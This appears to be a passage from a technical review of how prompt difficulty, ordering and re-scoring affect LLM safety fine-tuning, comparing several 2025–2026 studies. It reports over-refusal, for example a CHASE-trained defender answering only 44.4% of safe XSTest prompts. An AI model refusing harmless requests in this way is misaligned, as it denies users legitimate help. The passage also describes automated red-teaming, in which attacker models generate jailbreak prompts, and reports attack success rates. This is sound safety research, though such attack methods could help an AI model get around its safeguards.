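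Three comparisons isolate the effect of the coefficient. The table shows StrongREJECT scores under two jailbreak methods, with 1 being the best possible score. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older reinforcement-learning method.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B, unweighted | Llama-3.1-8B, weighted | Qwen-2-7B, unweighted | Qwen-2-7B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
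| PPO | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GRPO with the learned reward models | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Weighting improved every score, but a jump from 0.60 to 0.88 is surprisingly large for weights that differ so little, and Cheng and colleagues report no variation between seeds. A useful control would assign the same set of weights to prompts at random; if the scores still rose, difficulty would not be the reason.

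The tests also don't show whether the weighted models are better or only more cautious. Cheng and colleagues treat a higher refusal rate on XSTest as a better result, and they report no refusal rate for harmless prompts. Scores on mathematics and other general tasks did not fall.

### A null result on ordering

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five language models on mixtures of harmless Arabic prompts with helpful answers and harmful prompts with refusals. They arranged the examples in the training files with harmless ones first, with refusals first, alternately, or at random. They measured the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones.

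No arrangement was clearly better than the others. Random, alternating and refusals-first order each ranked first in four of the 15 combinations of model and mixture, and harmless-first order ranked first in the other three. This is as close as possible to an even split, which would be 3.75 wins each.

This is weak evidence about order, because the training software reshuffled the examples by default. The model may not have seen the refusals first even when the file listed them all first. The arrangements also sorted examples by type, not difficulty, so even a well-controlled null result would be little evidence about curricula.

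Refusal rates on harmless prompts still varied considerably among the four runs in each combination, typically by about 4 points and by as much as 11. When Zbib and colleagues repeated one chosen set-up per model with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most about 0.6 points, which suggests a range of only about 1 point among four runs. The cause of the larger differences is unclear. Given their size, a gap of a few points between single runs with different orderings is weak evidence that the ordering matters.

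The proportion of harmless examples had a more consistent effect than the arrangement of examples in the training file. For ALLaM, one of the Arabic-centric models, raising that proportion from 70% to 95% cut refusals of harmless prompts from 28.1% to 17.7%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 94.7% to 92.4%.

### How far do the studies conflict?

The table sets the five studies side by side.

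| Study | Difficulty score | Training method | Starting model | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Harmful rate over 64 responses | Supervised fine-tuning | Two Llama models with safety training | Hardest half, hardest first, against a random half | In mixed training, ASR about 3 points lower but 11–19 points more refusals of adversarially framed benign prompts |
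| Kumar and colleagues | Similarity of one response to a safe and an unsafe example | DPO | Three models with safety training removed | Order, sampling and reference updates | Harmful responses down from 23.5% to 9.9%, with about 4 points from order alone |
| *SAVeR²* | One minus the average reward | GRPO | Reasoning models after a short warm-up | Moderate against random difficulty | Reward converged only with selection; no safety scores for the random run |
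| Cheng and colleagues | Difference from a reference refusal | DPO, PPO and GRPO | Llama and Qwen chat models | Weight of each prompt | StrongREJECT score up by 0.04 to 0.28 |
| Zbib and colleagues | None | Supervised fine-tuning | Five Arabic-capable models | Arrangement of the training file | No consistent effect, but the software reshuffled the examples |

Part of the apparent conflict comes from differences between training methods. According to the earlier gradient calculation, a model learns very little from a prompt it rarely answers harmfully when it is trained with GRPO or with supervised fine-tuning on its own responses. DPO gives every pair the same factor of 0.5 at the start, however easy the pair is, because both responses come from the dataset and the model is still identical to its reference. An easy pair can therefore still be worth training on.

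DPO can also learn from prompts that the model always fails, which the other two methods can't use without outside help. This makes it easier to train on prompts of every difficulty with DPO.

The starting model matters at least as much. A curriculum on the workshop paper's 5,000 prompts would begin with the 2,607 that the 8B model never failed in 64 tries. Earlier safety training has already taught the model to handle these, so skipping them and starting with harder ones is compatible with a curriculum.

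A model without safety training fails most plain requests, and many of its hardest prompts would yield no safe responses. If 99% of its responses to a prompt are harmful, there is a 53% chance that 64 responses in a row will be harmful, which would exclude the prompt from the eligible pool. Selecting prompts by harmful rate would therefore remove many of the model's worst failures, and the model might need easier examples before it could respond safely to the rest.

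The studies also make it hard to separate the effect of prompt choice from that of prompt order. Gupta and colleagues' Hard and Random runs differ in both. Kumar and colleagues use a growing pool to control order, but it also gives easy pairs extra training. Only their Sequential run changes the order alone, and its advantage of about 4 points was measured with DPO on models without safety training.

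A developer could combine hard-prompt selection with an easy start by selecting the hardest half of the eligible pool, then training on those prompts from easiest to hardest. None of these studies tried this. On the 8B model, such a run would start with prompts on which the model fails about 6 times in 64 and end with those on which it fails nearly every time. Runs on the same prompts in reverse and random order, over several seeds and with the same total number of updates, would provide a comparison that isolates the effect of order in the setting where hard-example mining has been tested. The comparison would need to measure refusals of adversarially framed benign prompts as well as ASR, since the order could affect either.

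## Can difficulty be re-estimated while the model is being trained?

Difficulty can be re-estimated during training. In reinforcement learning, this takes almost no extra computation, because the model already has to write new responses at every step. Supervised fine-tuning needs extra sampling. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by scoring every prompt only once, using the model as it was before fine-tuning, as in a single round of bootstrapping.

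### How scores go stale

Training lowers the rate of harmful responses much faster on some prompts than on others. Suppose a pool contains six prompts, four of which use role-play. A developer samples 64 responses to each prompt, trains the model for 100 updates on other prompts that mostly use role-play, and then samples 64 new responses to each of the original six.

| Prompt | Harmful responses before training | After 100 updates |
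|---|---|---|
| A (role-play) | 50 | 4 |
| B (role-play) | 38 | 2 |
| C (role-play) | 24 | 0 |
| D (hypothetical scenario) | 16 | 13 |
| E (hypothetical scenario) | 9 | 8 |
| F (role-play) | 6 | 0 |

The hardest half is A, B and C under the old scores, but D, E and A under the new ones, which also remove C and F from the eligible pool. The model now fails about 3% of the time on A, B and C, compared with 13% on D, E and A. The earlier gradient argument implies that new safe responses to D, E and A would produce gradients about four times as large as those from new safe responses to A, B and C.

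The scores in the workshop paper probably became outdated too, although Gupta and colleagues did not sample again to check. The Hard run on the 8B model covered its 1,000 hardest prompts in the first 100 updates, at ten prompts per update. The next prompts had harmful rates of 10–20% before training. But by update 119, the halfway point, the attack success rate on held-out WildJailbreak prompts had fallen from 11.5% to 2.1%, so the model probably had few failures left to correct on the last prompts in the hardest half.

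New scores could also reveal over-refusal. By the halfway point, the 8B model refuses most adversarially framed benign prompts. If the pool included these prompts and they were ranked by refusal rate, they would be the hardest at that point, and the next updates would teach the model to answer them.

### What it costs to score again

OHEM can score its candidates again at every step because each score takes only a forward pass, which uses little compute. For prompts, repeating the full scoring after each of the 119 updates would require generating about 38 million responses to choose around 1,200 training examples.

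Scoring less often is more realistic. One extra round halfway through training, limited to the 8B model's eligible pool, would take about 153,000 responses, roughly half as many as the original scoring.

A developer could also copy OHEM more closely by comparing only a few prompts at a time. Before each update, the model would write eight responses to each of 20 random prompts and then train on the ten prompts with the most failures. Over 119 updates, this would take about 19,000 responses, or 6% as many as the original scoring. The scores would describe the current model, but they would be rough, since a prompt with a true harmful rate of 10% shows no failures in eight responses 43% of the time.

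The option that takes the least compute is to rank prompts by the current model's loss on the stored safe responses. This requires no new responses and no judge, and the model can process each stored response in one pass because all the tokens are already known. However, this loss is only loosely correlated with the harmful rate. Gupta and colleagues tested none of these options.

### Fresh estimates in reinforcement learning

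Each time GRPO trains on a prompt, it samples a new group of responses, and the share that are harmful is a new estimate of the prompt's harmful rate. A single group gives only a rough estimate. If two of eight responses are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 59%.

The estimate also comes too late to save any sampling, because the model has already written the responses by the time a group turns out to have zero variance and teach nothing. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, accepts this cost. Its dynamic sampling works as follows:

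1. Sample groups of responses for more prompts than the update needs.
2. Discard every group in which all the rewards are equal.
3. If too few groups remain, sample more prompts until the batch is full.

Dynamic sampling has to generate more responses to fill each batch as the model gets safer, because more groups have zero variance. For the 8B model's 5,000 prompts, about 70% of groups of eight responses would have zero variance before training. Filling a batch with ten useful groups would then take about 33 groups, or about 270 responses instead of 80. If training raised the zero-variance share to 90%, it would take 100 groups.

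Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, try to avoid this overhead by predicting difficulty before the model writes anything. Their method, DEPO, adds a small language model that predicts from each prompt what share of the main model's answers will be correct. This predictor learns from the groups of answers that the main model produces during training. It only learns for the first 100 steps, then starts discarding prompts whose predicted success rate is below 20% or above 80%. In one run, this removed about 41% of prompts.

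Predictors like this tend to guess close to the average for every prompt, so nearly all prompts would fall inside the 20–80% band. Zhao and colleagues counter this with an extra loss on pairs of prompts. If prompt $i$ is harder than prompt $j$ and their predicted difficulties are $\hat d_i$ and $\hat d_j$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - (\hat d_i - \hat d_j)\bigr),$$

which is zero only when the predictor puts the harder prompt ahead by a margin of at least $m$.

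The table compares four methods of training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks.

| Method | How it measures difficulty | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No filtering | 37.9% | 528 |
| Polaris | By sampling, between stages of training | 38.7% | 584 |
| DEPO | By prediction, before each step | 39.4% | 530 |
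| DAPO | By sampling, at each step | 39.8% | 905 |

DEPO achieved most of DAPO's gain with almost no more compute than GRPO. DAPO changes GRPO in other ways besides adding dynamic sampling. When Zhao and colleagues kept those other changes but replaced dynamic sampling with their predictor, accuracy reached 40.3% using 530 GPU-hours. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO's advantage over GRPO was only 0.3 to 1.5 points across three datasets, and was smallest where most problems were already moderately difficult.

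Zhao and colleagues tested the predictor only on mathematics, and the difficulty of safety prompts may be harder to predict. The predictor uses only a prompt's wording, and Angell and colleagues found that the rate of harmful responses can differ enormously between paraphrases. It also gets no direct feedback on the prompts it discards, so it could keep rejecting a useful one.

The 20–80% band would also need to change for supervised fine-tuning. On the untrained 8B model, it would keep only 691 of the 5,000 prompts and drop the 120 hardest along with the easy ones. The model can still learn from those 120 through supervised fine-tuning wherever a safe response exists, so a developer would need only the lower limit on difficulty.

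### When safety training runs out of signal

Zero-variance groups may be why one attempt at safety training with GRPO failed. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer with only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. They saw no learning when they trained the model on these prompts with GRPO.

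Latif and colleagues attribute this to saturation. With eight prompts per step and 300 steps, GRPO returned to each prompt about 80 times. During training, the model also had a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to refuse harmful requests. It could therefore soon give eight good refusals to a harmful prompt, or eight equally helpful answers to a harmless one, and would then learn nothing from that prompt. This remains a hypothesis because they did not record how many groups of eight responses had zero variance in reward.

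Latif and colleagues' other results only partly fit this explanation. In exploratory runs, 21.3% of responses were unsafe after training on 30 prompts and 23.7% after training on 50, compared with 15.4% for the untrained model. A model that gets no signal should change little. They add that the few prompts that still produced mixed groups would have dominated the updates, which could explain why the model got worse. The runs may also have differed in their seeds and amounts of training.

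More prompts did not solve the problem. With 1,000 of them, the unsafe rate was 15.2%, which is indistinguishable from no training.

Evolution strategies, which don't compare responses to the same prompt, did better. At each step, this method makes slightly altered copies of the model (30 here) and moves the weights towards the copies whose responses score best. Two copies can have different average scores even if each copy's responses to a given prompt are always equally good. The method cut the unsafe rate to 9.9% with the original 30 prompts and a constant pull back towards the starting weights. However, it used 90,000 responses, compared with 19,200 for GRPO, and each result comes from one training run.

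Dynamic sampling can fail too, as Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) found in *Paved with True Intents*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify prompts as harmful or safe, using about 1,300 prompts chosen for their difficulty. A response got no reward if its label or format was wrong, so in many groups every reward was zero. DAPO rejected whole batches and kept sampling replacements until it reached its generation limit, which ended training early.

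Stopping early did little harm to the DAPO model, which reached an average F1 score of 0.824 on five benchmarks, compared with 0.836 for GRPO. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) GRPO wastes computation on zero-variance groups, but they don't cause it to stop. Limiting DAPO's resampling, then continuing training with the useful groups already found, would probably have prevented the early stop.

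All-zero groups also slowed GRPO when Ferrao and colleagues started from a model they had already fine-tuned on the task. That model skipped the reasoning section that the new format required, so it earned almost no reward for several passes through the data. It then recovered and reached 0.826.

### Finding new hard prompts as the model improves

Re-scoring a fixed pool of prompts helps only while the model still fails on some of them. Several methods therefore look for new hard prompts after each round of training. MART (2023) is an early example. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as alternating between two models. One writes prompts that draw unsafe responses from the other, which then trains on safe responses to those prompts.

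*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train both an attacking model and a defender, the model being made safer. The defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trains on about 800 prompts from the attacker that it has answered harmfully and about 800 plain harmful requests that it already refuses.

The first stage of the defender's training is GRPO with six responses per prompt. A harmful answer gets a reward of 0, and a refusal gets

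$$0.55 + 0.45\,Q,$$

where $Q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the refusal explains itself and offers safe alternatives. A group of six refusals can therefore still contain differences to learn from, whereas six harmful answers all get 0. After this stage, the defender refused 48% of the attacking model's prompts, up from 0%. The 0% may exaggerate the gain, because Markasserithodi and colleagues had selected these prompts for getting a harmful answer. A prompt that the untrained model answers harmfully only half the time could pass that test and then get a refusal on the next try.

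The second stage is supervised fine-tuning. The partly trained defender generates several responses to each hard prompt at a temperature of 1.5, and the best refusal becomes the target. The training data also includes refusals of the plain requests and helpful answers to ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

The resulting model was safer against five attack methods that it had not seen in training. Its mean StrongREJECT score (lower is safer) fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. When Markasserithodi and colleagues ran the same two stages on hard prompts from one existing attack method, the mean score fell by only 28.6%. That second model resisted the method it had trained on much better than the first model did, but improved little against most of the others. A pool of very hard prompts can therefore be too narrow.

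The gain in safety came with a large loss of helpfulness. The defender's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest drops in areas such as mathematics and science. It complied with only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and with only 8% of those set in a harmless context such as a game or a story. It refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca prompts, but its training data included helpful answers to prompts from the same source. So adding harmless data prevented refusals of ordinary requests, but not of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks or sound dangerous. This is roughly what we would expect from Gupta and colleagues' choice of benign prompts.

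Markasserithodi and colleagues then repeated the cycle, training the attacking model against the improved defender and collecting the new attacks that succeeded. The mean score fell further, to 0.162 after the second round and 0.115 after the third. They report the loss of helpfulness only for the first round, so the later gains may have come with even more refusals.

ReSI builds a check on helpfulness into the loop. In each round, it collects new failures of the current model, compares several ways of training on them in small trials, and runs the most promising ones in full. It accepts a new model only if three conditions hold:

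- The new model is safer than the current one.
- It answers harmless prompts nearly as often as the original model did.
- It follows instructions nearly as well as the original model did.

Comparing each candidate's helpfulness with the original model's keeps small losses from adding up. If each round could lose 2 points relative to the round before, five rounds could lose 10. When a candidate refuses too many harmless prompts, ReSI adds harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones and trains again. Of these safety methods, this comes closest to OHEM's self-correcting balance. ReSI can also mix in examples from earlier rounds so that old failures don't return.

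Zheng and colleagues ran the loop on four models until no candidate met all three conditions. The table shows the results before and after the loop. X-Teaming is a multi-turn attack that they did not use in training.

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak, ASR | X-Teaming, ASR | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
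| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

These are much better trade-offs than those in CHASE or the workshop paper, although XSTest is an easier test of over-refusal than adversarially framed benign prompts. The check also protects only the abilities it measures. Ministral's accuracy fell on two benchmarks that the check doesn't include, from 71.2% to 66.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 73.4% to 70.1% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

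It is unclear how much of the gain comes from collecting new failures, because ReSI also searches for the best training method in every round, and Safin improved after a single round. A useful comparison would keep the search but reuse the first round's failures throughout. ReSI doesn't rank prompts by how often they produce harmful responses. A single harmful response makes a prompt a candidate for training, so the experiment tests whether new failures help, not whether the hardest ones help most.

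### Prompts that always fail

If a prompt always gets a harmful response, there is no safe response to train on. Gupta and colleagues dropped at most 8 such prompts per model, few enough that a person could write the missing safe responses by hand. A model with weaker safety training could have far too many for that.

Gupta and colleagues propose borrowing responses from a safer model, having the target model rewrite each one, and using the same three judges to check the results. Without the rewriting, the loss could be high even if the target model were already likely to refuse, because it may assign low probability to another model's wording. Much of the update would then go into copying the other model's style.

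Markasserithodi and colleagues already use refusals written by a separate language model when the partly trained defender produces none for a prompt. They don't report how many prompts needed this, so it's hard to tell whether these refusals contributed to the fall in the MT-Bench score.

Latif and colleagues' system prompt can produce safe responses without a second model. They use it during training, to draw refusals from a model that would otherwise always answer harmfully, and remove it for testing. But if their explanation for GRPO's failure is right, the system prompt replaced groups of eight harmful responses with groups of eight refusals. Using it for only half of the responses in each group might keep the groups mixed. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, so a developer could add the system prompt when sampling safe responses and leave it out of the training examples.

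Some of these prompts may need no outside help if the developer scores them again later. If training on other prompts lowers a prompt's harmful rate from 99% to 90%, the chance that all 64 responses are harmful drops from 53% to about 0.1%, so the model will almost certainly produce at least one safe response of its own.
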